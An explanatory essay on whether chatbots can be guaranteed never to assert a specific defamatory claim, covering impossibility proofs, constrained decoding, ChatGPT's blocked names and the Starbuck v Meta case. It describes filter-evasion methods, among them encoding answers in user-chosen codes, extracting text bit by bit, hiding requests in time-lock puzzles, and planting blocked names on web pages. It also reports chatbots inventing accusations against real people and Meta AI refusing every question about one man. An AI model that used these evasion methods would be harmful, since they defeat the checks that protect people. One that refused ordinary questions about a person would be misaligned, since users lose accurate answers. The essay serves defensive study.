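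Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023 and asked for a remedy to make the damaging activities "cease and desist". No judge has ruled on whether the summary defamed him. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found that he had accepted an arbitration clause in the terms of his Microsoft account. It sent the dispute to a private arbitrator, paused the lawsuit and denied his request for an injunction as moot.

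"Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud" asserts the target claim if the user asked about the architect. If the user asked about the other Nora Pellworth's trial, the sentence is true and the system should be free to say it. If the user typed only the name, the developer doesn't know which woman the user means, and the answer has to make clear which one it is about.

Google's overview eventually did something like this. By the time of the Munich judgment, it warned users not to confuse the publisher's shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, and the publishers' case did not cover that new text. Some people would still prefer that answers leave their name out of any discussion of fraud. That is a demand about association, and a system can explain who was actually convicted without breaking a guarantee never to assert that the named person was.

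### Software that confuses use with mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words to say something and mentioning them, for example to quote or reject them. A guard that doesn't make this distinction will block the denial and the corrected quotation in the table, which are the answers the architect most wants people to see.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues found that language models often mistook mention for use. They gave models examples of hate speech and misinformation, along with replies that rebutted them. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, made this mistake in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When the researchers asked it only to detect misinformation, it wrongly flagged 10% of the rebuttals, and 25% of those that contained quotation marks. Explaining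 the distinction in the prompt, with examples and an instruction to reason step by step, reduced the share of rebuttals wrongly flagged from 10% to 4%. The share of real misinformation that the model caught fell from 92% to 90%.

Newer, stronger models can do much better than GPT-4. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, tested the distinction on misogynistic slurs in a mixture of Hindi and English. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same slur, one using it against a woman and the other condemning its use. The best of five simple classifiers judged both sentences correctly in 82% of the 72 pairs, and its only errors were abusive sentences that it missed. A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly. However, the sentences came from templates and the model had already seen how the test worked, so this result shows what is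 possible in easy conditions.

Specialised moderation programs can still fail badly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how they treat slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. A guard model called WildGuard flagged every such use as a harmful request. This may be partly because the examples were free-standing texts, but the researchers scored WildGuard on its judgment of requests.

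These studies are about slurs and misinformation, so their error rates do not carry over to accusations against an architect. Kwon's results are more relevant because they concern the words that turn an assertion into a denial, a hedge or a report. Word lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions in text that Kwon had not used to build them. English has far more ways to hedge or attribute a claim than to negate one. When Kwon added 40 phrases to catch unusual hedges and attributions, the list's success rate rose from 25% to 92% on the examples that had inspired them, but it was only 14% on a new set.

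On the same 200 sentences for each task, a language model found 79% of the hedges, compared with 62% for the lists, and 60% of the attributions, compared with 45%. But even a guard that finds every "not" must still identify what the word negates. For example, "Not only did the architect deny it, she was convicted of fraud" contains a negation and a denial but still asserts the target claim.

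## What the impossibility proofs show and what they leave open

Guards let some accusations through and block some corrections. Better software has reduced these errors, but since 2023 several groups of researchers have published proofs that appear to limit how far the errors can be reduced. Some of the proofs imply that no guard can be perfect, others that a determined user can always get past a model's training, and others that every model must sometimes output falsehoods. If any of them covers the target claim, the developer cannot promise to suppress that claim and still answer everything else. But each proof depends on assumptions, and most of these are poorly suited to the case of a single accusation against one architect.

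### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues prove the most general result. They treat a chatbot as a *generator*, a program that turns a prompt and a series of random choices into a finite text. A generator is *full* if it can output every finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. A *policy* is the set of forbidden texts. A *guard* is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". A *sound guard* blocks every forbidden output but may also block permitted ones. An *exact guard* blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

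The theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given text.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to check a text against the policy. The guard requires a prompt as well as a text, so they can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until one makes the generator produce that text. The search must end because the generator is full. They can then give the guard the prompt and the text, and its verdict will be correct because the guard is exact. This procedure works for every text, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy.

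If a policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, adding a list of corrections would produce a program that decides the policy. A sound guard never allows a forbidden text, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Some policies are undecidable. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a user's files. If we add a file-deleting command to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes the files only if the original program finishes. A guard that could always recognise file-deleting programs would therefore also solve Turing's problem. Amer and colleagues use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove a similar result for a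 policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one.

The paper lists cases that the theorem does not rule out. A ban on particular phrases is decidable, since a simple program can find them in one pass through the text. A guard can therefore enforce the rule "never output the words 'Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud'" exactly, although that rule would also block a denial that repeats those words.

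An exact guard is also possible in principle if outputs have a maximum length, as they do in every real chatbot. The number of possible outputs is then finite, and a guard could look each one up in a table. That table would be far too large to write, since even twenty tokens allow about 10^94 sequences, but there may be a much shorter way to get the same verdicts. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out an exact guard for a particular system with limited outputs, or show that such a guard would require a lot of computation.

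The theorem also gives no minimum error rate. A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely in use, because some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what a system outputs. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted text less than once in a thousand outputs. But someone first has to sort the texts in that set correctly into permitted and forbidden.

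They also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts and the generator is full, no single algorithm can determine from the code, for every guard, whether that guard is sound. A court therefore could not commission one program to check every developer's guard. An expert might still prove that a particular guard is sound, and the proof is trivial for a guard that blocks everything.

A monitor that observes every action of a running program can exactly enforce some rules without judging text in advance. It can enforce a ban on deleting files, for example, because it only has to stop a deletion when the program attempts it. With an accusation, however, the harmful action is delivering the text, so the monitor would have to classify the text first.

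To apply the theorem to the architect, someone would have to show that no algorithm can recognise the accusation against her. Amer and colleagues do not try to show this for any claim about a person. Their undecidable examples concern arithmetic, programs and an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that the example of the reader is not a theorem about persuasion.

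### Codes and harmless pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued earlier against filtering by meaning in *LLM Censorship* (2023), which they revised as *Position* (2024). They begin with Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result. Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Language models can write programs, so no filter can recognise every harmful program they might write.

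Glukhov and colleagues conclude from this that filtering text by its meaning is an undecidable problem in general. Their proof covers only text that describes a program, so it does not cover a sentence about a fraud conviction, which can be understood without running anything. They acknowledge that their conclusion goes further than their proof, and add that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

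The argument about coded outputs is harder to dismiss because it also applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow a user's instructions to rewrite its answer in any reversible code, and that a coded text counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can decode it. It also assumes that the filter receives only the output, with no information about which code the user chose.

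Under these assumptions, a filter has to block everything or nothing. If it permits one text, w, and blocks another, y, a user could choose a code that swaps w and y and leaves every other text alone. When the model's uncoded answer would have been y, its coded answer is w, and the user can turn w back into y. A coded y is the same text as an ordinary w, so the filter has to block w as well. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

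This does not contradict the result that an exact guard exists for outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues explain that their policy is a fixed set of texts, whereas the forbidden set here depends on what the recipient can decode.

A very simple code can convey the target claim. A user could tell the chatbot to answer "red" for yes and "blue" for no, then ask whether the architect was convicted of fraud. "Red" would then assert the target claim just as "Yes" would, but a guard that received only that word would have no reason to block it. A guard that also receives the user's instructions can work out the code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their all-or-nothing theorem does not cover such filters. The guard still has to understand whatever instructions the user invents, however. In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could hold a conversation in code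 and give unsafe answers that other models did not recognise as harmful.

They also describe how a user can obtain forbidden material without any forbidden output. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combines them. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. In an extreme version, a system has only two permitted outputs, and the user treats one as 0 and the other as 1. By asking for one binary digit at a time, the user can reconstruct any text the model is able to produce. Only a system with a single possible output would be completely safe from this.

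Glukhov and colleagues recognise that the attack is limited because the user must already know how the pieces fit together. Someone could get a chatbot to produce the accusation against the architect one letter at a time, but they would have to know the accusation to ask for the right letters, so they would learn nothing from the chatbot. The pair of true answers about a library and a conviction is more worrying, because a user can combine them into a false belief by accident.

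These arguments are discouraging for dangerous knowledge because the model contains what the user wants to extract. But if a model treats the architect as having no conviction, its honest answer in any code is "no", so there is no false accusation to extract. A user can still dictate the accusation and ask the model to encode it, but then the user is the source of the claim. Codes are therefore a serious problem mainly when a guard covers up a false belief that the model still has. In that case they are a worse problem than for dangerous knowledge, because "yes" or "no" takes only one bit and a recipe takes thousands.

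Glukhov and colleagues do suggest one way to obtain a guarantee by restricting the system to inputs and outputs its provider has approved in advance. The system would then amount to a large lookup table. The provider could check every combination, although there might be far too many for this to be practical, and the system would lose most of its usefulness.

### Filters with too little time

An exact guard might exist and still be too slow to use. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. In practice most guards are much smaller than the models they protect, because a large guard would add cost and delay.

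The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages "to the future". Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that many computers working in parallel cannot shorten. The standard version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes:

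r^(2^t) mod n

For example, take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who does not know the factors of 77 has to square ten times to get the answer, 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. The shortcut hardly matters with numbers this small, but real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and a much larger t.

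In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. The attacker uses those digits in place of the random choices a text generator makes when it writes an innocent prompt, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt. A specially built model can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter that doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle can do no better than guess.

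This result assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Cryptographers believe both assumptions but have not proved either. The result also requires innocent prompts to be varied enough that the digits can be hidden in them. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), includes stronger variants that defeat any filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, even if the filter is slower than the model. One variant needs only one-way functions but assumes that the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker encrypts with the model's public key. Both variants require a model that cooperates with its attackers.

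The main proof also uses a special model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the theorem replaces an honest model with a malicious one built for the purpose, and does not show that anyone can break into a given chatbot. They add that it does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though such a filter might have weaknesses of its own. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside regulator's filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This reply is convincing for a regulator with no access to the model, but less so for a developer that trains its own model and can choose how much computing power to give the filter.

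The theorem about output filters is stronger in one way, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues build a second one whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, but which are harmful according to a specially constructed measure. This measure can take far longer to evaluate than the filter is allowed to run. Ball and colleagues have in mind outputs whose harm only becomes clear later, such as a business plan with subtly discriminatory effects.

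A defamatory sentence does its damage when someone reads it, and a reader would not recognize an accusation that took hours of puzzle-solving to find. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. That understates the difficulty of handling hedged claims and people who share a name, but their theorem gives no reason to think that an efficient filter could not catch a plain accusation. The theorem does suggest that a developer should not rely on screening users' questions, since an innocent-looking question can contain a hidden request.

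### Prompts that bring out a hidden tendency

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) presents a proof about the model itself. It concludes that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. Because softmax gives every token some probability, this sounds as if a user could get any model to assert anything.

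Their proof treats the model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, and α is its weight before anyone types a prompt. The proof needs α to be greater than zero, but it can be tiny. P₋ must also behave badly on average whatever the prompt, and its text must differ measurably from P₊'s. β measures how much evidence an average sentence from P₋ gives that it came from P₋ rather than P₊.

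Now give the model a prompt made of sentences that P₋ would typically write. The model continues the text according to which part is more likely to have written the beginning. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, so even a very small initial weight soon grows. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and P₋ becomes the more likely author after five sentences. To bring the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the worst level that the proof guarantees, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

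(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the parts of such a mixture, so the researchers trained a copy of the model to behave badly and used the copy's sentences as prompts. They estimated that the original would change its behaviour after about three sentences, close to what happened. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. In the theory, picking the best of several answers doesn't help much either. With β = 5, picking the best of 1,000 answers lengthens the required prompt by less than two sentences.

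The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about the mixture, because a positive probability alone is not enough. A model might accuse the architect in one sentence out of every million, at random, regardless of the prompt. The accusation would then have a positive probability, but no prompt could make it more likely. Applying the theorem to the target claim would require finding a part of the model that keeps accusing the architect in response to every prompt. Wolf and colleagues studied broad attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are more likely to pervade a body of text than a claim about one person.

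A mechanism like theirs could still affect her. The training text may include court reports about the other Nora Pellworth, and a prompt that imitates those reports would make similar text more likely. If the prompt also mentions the architect's buildings, the model could attribute the conviction to the architect. This is a good reason to expect that some prompts will elicit the claim, but it does not prove it.

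The theorem also covers only the model, whose internal numbers stay fixed while people use it. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers still gives a bad answer if all 1,000 are bad, but a guard can block them all and show a refusal instead. The deployed system may therefore be able to guarantee that it never makes a particular claim, even if the model inside it cannot.

### Models that must sometimes be wrong

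Two further proofs have titles that seem to rule out a guarantee. According to Amer and colleagues, *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, shows that any model a computer can run must be wrong about some set of correct answers that a computer can also work out. They report that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), by Kalai and Vempala, gives a lower limit on how often models hallucinate.

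The reasoning behind a result like the first one is simple. For any model, we can define the "correct" answer to each question as something other than the model's output. A computer can find these answers by running the model, and the model gets every one wrong. To make every model in a list wrong at least once, we can define the answer to question 1 so that it differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 so that it differs from model 2's, and so on.

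But the proof constructs these "correct" answers only to contradict the models, and it does not show that they match the real world on any particular question. The question of whether the architect has a fraud conviction has one true answer, and if that answer is "no", a program that always says "no" will always answer it correctly.

Kalai and Vempala's limit concerns real facts, but like the later result about birthdays, it is a limit on the rate of errors, so a developer can correct one particular error without violating it. The limit is a good reason to doubt a promise that a chatbot will never defame anyone, but it has little bearing on a promise about one accusation already identified.

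### What changes when the claim is fixed

A guard for the target claim only has to recognise outputs that mean the same thing as that claim, because a court has decided, or the developer has agreed, exactly which statement must not appear. It does not have to judge what is true, as a guard against all false statements would. If the architect were convicted of fraud next year, the claim would become true, but the guard should keep blocking it until someone changed the order or agreement.

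It would still need some facts about the world, because an answer can identify the architect without naming her. The developer can supply a list of her buildings, employers and former names, but no list will contain every description that could identify her.

Whether an exact guard exists depends on how the rule defines the forbidden outputs. The table gives four possible definitions.

| What the rule forbids | Does an exact guard exist? | Reason |
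|---|---|---|
| Any output that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search for the phrases. |
| Any output that a reasonable reader would understand to assert the target claim, with limits on the length of answers and conversations | In principle, once someone has settled every borderline case | There are only finitely many cases, but far too many to list. |
| Any output that logically implies the target claim, given the truths of arithmetic | No, if outputs can be of any length | Some of these implications are undecidable. |
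| Any output that some user could decode into the target claim | No, if the guard does not know the code | Any text could stand for the claim. |

Under the definition based on logical implication, undecidability can return even when the claim is fixed. Consider the sentence "Either A is true, or the architect was convicted of fraud", where A is a sentence of arithmetic. This sentence implies that the architect was convicted exactly when A is false. A guard that classified all such sentences correctly could therefore separate true arithmetic from false, which no algorithm can do. A rule based on what readers understand avoids this problem, because ordinary readers would not see an accusation in the sentence unless they could tell that A was false.

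That rule has a different weakness, because proving that a guard is sound would require an exact definition of what a reasonable reader understands, and nobody has one. The proofs in this section therefore do not show that recognising the accusation is impossible, but nobody has proved that any useful guard recognises it every time. Developers can measure a guard's miss rate, the share of forbidden outputs that it passes, and may be able to make it very low. To prove that the rate is zero, they would have to replace the reader's judgment with a formal rule, which will always treat some sentences differently from a reader.

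Soundness is easy to achieve if the developer is willing to lose permitted answers. A system that refuses every request never asserts the target claim. Neither does one that can only choose from a few approved answers that omit the claim, at least if nobody has agreed a code that gives those answers another meaning. The false alarm rate (the share of permitted outputs that a guard blocks) can make the loss of permitted answers look small. Withholding every answer about the architect would barely change that rate, because few of a chatbot's answers are about her. Such a guard would be sound only if it could recognise every answer about her, including those that do not name her.

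Codes remain a problem for any system that writes freely. The developer could limit its promise to answers that an ordinary reader can understand without a key from the user, which would cover nearly everything that might damage the architect's reputation. If the promise also covered coded answers, the system would have to refuse to write in code, even for harmless puzzles and cipher exercises. It would also have to recognise every code, including one in which an ordinary remark about a library means that its architect is a criminal.

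## Exact rules: blocked names, banned phrases and constrained generation

Amer and colleagues point out that a program can enforce a ban on fixed phrasings exactly. A developer can therefore prove that its system never puts "Pellworth" near "fraud", or that it answers questions about the architect only with paragraphs from an approved list. These proofs hold whatever users type, but the rule may block only a few of the ways to make the accusation.

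### Masking a word as the model writes

Constrained generation applies the rule while the model is writing, so the model never produces a forbidden text, even as a draft. The usual tool is a *finite automaton*. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) gives the standard definition: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of states in which the text may end.

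Suppose "Pellworth" and "fraud" may not appear within ten words of each other. The automaton starts in a state called "clear". When it reads "Pellworth", it starts a ten-word countdown during which "fraud" is forbidden, then returns to "clear". "Fraud" starts a similar countdown for "Pellworth". Each countdown has ten states, so with "clear" there are 21 permitted states, plus a forbidden state that the system must never enter. An automaton that reads single characters must also track half-spelled words, which takes a few hundred states.

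Now suppose the model has written "Nora Pellworth was convicted of". Three words have followed the surname, so the ban has seven words left to run. Before the decoder picks the next token, software works out which tokens would lead to the forbidden state. As *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) explains, a token is a fixed string, so from any given state it leads to exactly one next state. The token "fraud" leads to the forbidden state, so the software *masks* it. It sets the token's probability to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again:

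p′_i = p_i / (sum of p_j over all permitted tokens j)

The token "fra" stays available because it could begin "framing". If the decoder picks "fra", the software masks "ud" at the next step.

Scaling up the other tokens' probabilities can make a reworded accusation much more common. Suppose the model begins half of its answers with "Nora Pellworth designed the city library" and the other half with "Nora Pellworth was convicted of". It finishes the second opening with "fraud" nine times in ten and with "swindling her clients" once in ten. Without a mask, 5% of all answers accuse her of swindling. With "fraud" masked, every answer with the second opening does, so the share rises to 50%. If the developer instead discarded each finished answer that contained "fraud" and generated another, the share would be about 9%.

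Both methods enforce the ban perfectly, but masking makes the equivalent accusation ten times as common as with no ban. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two methods can give different probabilities. To match the second method's probabilities, masking software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would then complete a permitted text.

### What the proof guarantees

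Masking provably enforces a rule on any text that finishes, because at each step the software permits only tokens from which the text can still finish without breaking the rule. This holds for every prompt and every random draw, since the mask acts after the model has computed its probabilities. The mask removes options completely, while instructions and training only change their probabilities. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantee to what the decoder can emit. The guarantee doesn't cover what the model prefers or whether the output's meaning is correct.

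The software that computes the mask can still contain mistakes. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify an algorithm called GreatGramma. The algorithm keeps a model's output within a formal grammar, such as that of the data format JSON. They proved that it permits a token exactly when some continuation leads to a valid output. They believe this is the first such proof to cover this kind of algorithm from end to end.

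It was needed because earlier work by Park and others had found that several fast algorithms were wrong. Some let invalid outputs through, some masked valid tokens, and some never finished their preparations, even for simple grammars. The published design of GreatGramma also had an error, which could let a text end in the middle of a unit. The corrected theorem holds only under certain conditions. For example, every single character must also be a token, and spaces must separate units without changing the meaning, which may rule out programming languages such as Python.

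A ban on two words appearing near each other is simpler to enforce than a data format, because a permitted text is still permitted if it is cut short. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) extends the method to models that fill in many positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right.

For computer code, a guarantee can even cover what the code does when it runs. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that ensures scripts run to completion without errors. This is possible because a programming language, unlike English, has exact rules for the effect of each line.

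### One string, many token sequences

Forbidding the single token "fraud" does not reliably prevent a model from writing the word, because different token sequences can spell the same string. Bhat and colleagues give the example of "12", which can be one token or a "1" followed by a "2". If the vocabulary contains all the pieces, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the five letters of "fraud", and banning the single token removes only one of them. "Pellworth" can be divided in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The model may rarely use the other sequences while the usual token is available, but masking that token shifts its probability to others such as "fra", and "ud" can follow.

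A rare surname may have no token of its own. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 store "Obama", "Trump" and "Müller" as whole tokens. The models probably assemble "Pellworth" from pieces, and forbidding a piece such as "worth" would damage much unrelated text. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes a line of research that attributes many errors in constrained generation to the mismatch between tokens and the units of formal languages.

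An automaton that reads the characters the tokens spell solves this, because all 16 ways of splitting "fraud" into tokens then lead to the same forbidden state. It would still miss "fr-aud" and "fraud" spelled with a Cyrillic "а", which looks identical on the screen, because these are different strings. Software can first convert known look-alikes to a standard form, but the proof then covers only the look-alikes on the software's list.

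### The ten answers under two bans

The table applies two bans to the ten answers about the architect from the earlier discussion of what counts as asserting the claim. The narrow ban keeps "Pellworth" and "fraud" at least ten words apart. If the question or the answer mentions Pellworth, the wide ban forbids the answer from containing "fraud", "swindl-", "guilty", "convict-", "prison" or the German "Betrug" and "verurteilt". The user's question contains her name, so the wide ban applies to all ten answers.

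| Answer | Asserts the claim? | Narrow ban | Wide ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A jury found her guilty of swindling her clients" | Yes | Misses it | Catches it |
| German translation | Yes | Misses it | Catches it |
| "Yes" | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hint about court records | No | Permits it | Permits it |
| "She was reportedly convicted of fraud" | Yes | Misses it | Catches it |
| Denial that mentions the other Nora Pellworth | No | Wrongly forbids it | Wrongly forbids it |
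| Quotation of the chatbot's error | No | Permits it | Wrongly forbids it |
| Chapter of a novel | No | Forbids it if her surname is near "fraud" | Wrongly forbids it |
| Summary of a pasted article | No | Permits it | Wrongly forbids it |
| Two true statements that merge the women | Yes | Misses it, unless "fraud" happens to be nearby | Catches it |

The narrow ban doesn't reliably catch any of the five assertions, mostly because the model can avoid it by using "she" instead of the name. The wide ban catches four, but it also blocks four of the five harmless answers and any accurate report of the other woman's conviction. Adding "yes" to the list would catch the fifth assertion but make the chatbot useless for most other questions about either woman.

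Masking can also cause the answer to attribute the conviction to someone else. In the denial, the software masks "Pellworth" after "She has no fraud conviction. A different Nora", so the decoder has to choose another continuation. If it chooses a different surname, the answer attributes the conviction to a third woman. Blocking the finished draft avoids this, but the user gets a refusal instead of a correct answer.

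### Names that ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI has used a much broader ban. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect, which suggests that the software checked answers as well as prompts.

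Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect. ChatGPT had falsely implicated Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, in a bribery scandal, and a Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name about a month after he threatened to sue. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. The Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody could explain why the television journalist David Faber was included.

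Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer ChatGPT's block was for. OpenAI said that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a syndicated New York Times report. The professor was David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the confusion disrupted the professor's travel, payments and letters for years. OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to his case.

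Blocking a name as a string of text affects everyone who shares it. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, after which the chatbot refused to acknowledge the name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days, while the other names stayed blocked. According to Entrepreneur, ChatGPT then replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context.

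A full name block protects against the target claim much better than a ban on nearby words. It stops "Was Nora Pellworth convicted of fraud?" before the model can answer "Yes". It also removes every true statement about her that uses her name, and Turley complained that ChatGPT had first defamed academics and then "effectively erased" them. Techdirt called hard-coded blocks a cheap but unsustainable way to avoid legal threats. Name blocks also carry a security risk. Entrepreneur mentions a theory from the technology site Ars Technica that they give attackers a new way to interfere with a chatbot. For example, someone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising it.

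Blocking a name doesn't stop a model from making claims that identify the person without using the name. Binns and Edwards predicted that filters that look for an exact name would miss some text they should block and block some text they should allow. A lawsuit against Meta describes both errors.

### What Meta did about Robby Starbuck

In August 2024 the American activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck learned that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and told people he had been arrested over it. In his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), he says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been charged with a crime. His lawyer wrote to Meta on the day he found out. Eighteen days later, Meta's lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed. The complaint includes examples of Meta AI repeating the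 accusation that December.

Starbuck alleges that by April 2025, Meta had removed nearly everything about him from the chatbot's written answers. Users who asked about him on Meta AI's website got the reply, "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." Starbuck argues that this made things worse, because people would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

He also alleges that the accusation still appeared in two places. When he asked who was credited with changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, Meta AI named him. In reply to his next prompt, it stated that he had been involved in the riot. The voice feature in Meta's Instagram and Facebook apps also repeated the accusation, claimed that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and had promoted Holocaust denial, and suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

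No court tested these allegations, because the parties settled in August 2025. Under the settlement, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing hallucinations and political bias, according to LegalReader's *Anti-DEI Conservative Settles Defamation Lawsuit with Meta* (2025). Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly, according to BizCommunity's *Courts Confront Growing Wave Of AI-Driven Misinformation Claims*. When Starbuck sued, Meta told Fortune only that it had released updates to its models and would continue to do so.

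If the complaint is accurate, better engineering could have prevented some of these accusations. The written answer about the riot contained the words "Robby Starbuck", so Meta was apparently checking for his name in questions but not in answers. An automaton applied to the output would have blocked that sentence, but not the same accusation with "he" in place of the name. The spoken accusations show that a block in one product does not apply to the company's other products, so the developer has to install the mask in every product the promise covers.

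### Answers that someone has approved in advance

An accurate answer would help someone in Starbuck's position more than silence. His complaint quotes other chatbots that told users there was no credible evidence that he had been at the Capitol. A developer could guarantee an answer like that by writing it in advance. For the architect, the developer might prepare twenty short texts about her career, her buildings and the existence of a different Nora Pellworth. The system would then have to answer any question about her with one of those texts or decline.

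Binns and Edwards contrast language models with a traditional database, where a tester can check every possible input and the finite set of responses. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) similarly contrasts Meta AI with voice assistants that retrieve fixed answers. With an approved list, users can still ask anything, but reviewers only need to check the outputs. The model can only choose from the list, though it may pick an irrelevant text. If reviewers have read all twenty texts and none asserts the target claim, no prompt, temperature setting or model update can make this part of the system assert it.

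Each approved text has to make sense on its own, because the user's question can change what it means. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is correct if the user asked how often a tax report is due, but terrible advice if the user asked how often to shower. Similarly, "Court records confirm this" would be harmless after a question about a planning dispute, but would assert the target claim after a question about fraud. Each text therefore has to state its subject and identify the woman it describes. It should not begin with "Yes" or "No", and no two texts should suggest something false when a user reads them one after the other.

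The system must also show each text in full. Suppose one of them reads "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud, but she is not the architect of the same name". If a length limit cut the answer off after "fraud", the words shown could assert the target claim. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a decoder that always keeps a verified ending in reserve, so that it can complete its output within the limit. A simpler solution is to have the model output only a text's number and have ordinary software display the text.

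With this method, a chatbot can no longer do most of what people use it for. A user could not get a comparison of the architect's library with another building unless someone had written one. Twenty texts in ten languages need 200 reviews, and more each time she finishes a building. Like any guard, the reviewers have to judge what a reasonable reader would understand, but they have only a few pages to check and can take their time.

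A harder problem comes before the system chooses a text, because it first has to recognise that the question concerns her. If it misses "Who designed the city library, and has she ever been in trouble?", the question goes to the ordinary model, which can write anything. The probability of failure on questions about her is then

(share of questions that the system fails to recognise) × (share of those that produce the claim)

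If both shares are one in a thousand, the result is one in a million. But that is an average for ordinary use, and a hostile user will look for questions the system does not recognise.

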